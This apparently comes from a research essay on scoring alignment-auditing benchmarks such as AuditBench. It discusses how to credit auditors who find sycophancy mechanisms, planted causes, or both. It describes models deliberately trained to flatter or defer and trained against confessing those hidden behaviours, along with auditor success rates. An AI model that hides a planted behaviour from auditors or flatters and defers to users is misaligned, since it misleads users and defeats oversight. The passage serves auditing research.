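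transfer from A to B = change in B with A's vector / change in B with B's own vector

The value is near 1 if A's vector works as well as B's own and near 0 if it does nothing. In Baez and colleagues' experiment, transfer from opinions to facts was 64/68, or 0.94, in Gemma and 11/22, or 0.5, in Llama. Because the signs of the changes are unknown, Llama's value could instead be −0.5, so an answer key would need to record the signs.

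Suppose a third auditor reports one vector that halves both praise and agreement. That vector could mix two separate components. The auditor should therefore get credit for a shared component only if a vector built from praise alone also changes agreement, and one built from agreement alone also changes praise. The benchmark's designers should decide in advance how much transfer to require.

An auditor who passes this test should still have to say which forms of sycophancy the tendency covers, because a component involved in giving in on both facts and opinions might play no role in compliments.

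Benchmark designers may not know the right answer, because they plant behaviours rather than mechanisms. They would have to measure transfer between forms of sycophancy before writing the answer key, and leave the entry unscored if the results were unclear.

An easier first step would be to test AuditBench's flattery models for deference, and vice versa. Sheshadri and colleagues already have automated tests for both behaviours. If training a model to flatter also made it defer to users, the answer key for that model should list both.

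### Separate entries for cause and mechanism

The designers of a model with a planted behaviour know what training caused it, because they chose the data, but they don't necessarily know which directions or attention heads produce it. AuditBench plants each behaviour in two ways, through demonstrations and through documents. Two models can therefore show the same deference after different training, and nobody can tell from their behaviour alone whether they use the same mechanism.

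The training method also affects how easily an auditor can find the behaviour. Averaged across tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger version. A benchmark that recorded only the form of sycophancy would not show this difference.

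Claims about causes and mechanisms also need different evidence. An auditor has to change the data and retrain the model to show that the data caused a behaviour, but has to change certain heads while the model runs to show that those heads produce it. Identifying the heads, as Auditor B did, doesn't explain why training made the model follow wrong answers, and finding a biased set of preference data wouldn't reveal which heads were involved.

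*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to exposing the hidden behaviour in Marks and colleagues' model. An auditor who finds the relevant data but not the mechanism should get credit only for finding the cause.

The cause entry is harder to write when nobody deliberately planted the sycophancy. In OLMo 3, preference training increased caving even though the preferred responses agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. An auditor could correctly blame preference training and still be wrong to blame a preference for agreement in the data. The answer key must therefore name both the training stage and the feature of the data responsible, and cite a retraining experiment that supports them. Without that experiment, designers can still score the form and the mechanism but should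 not score the cause.
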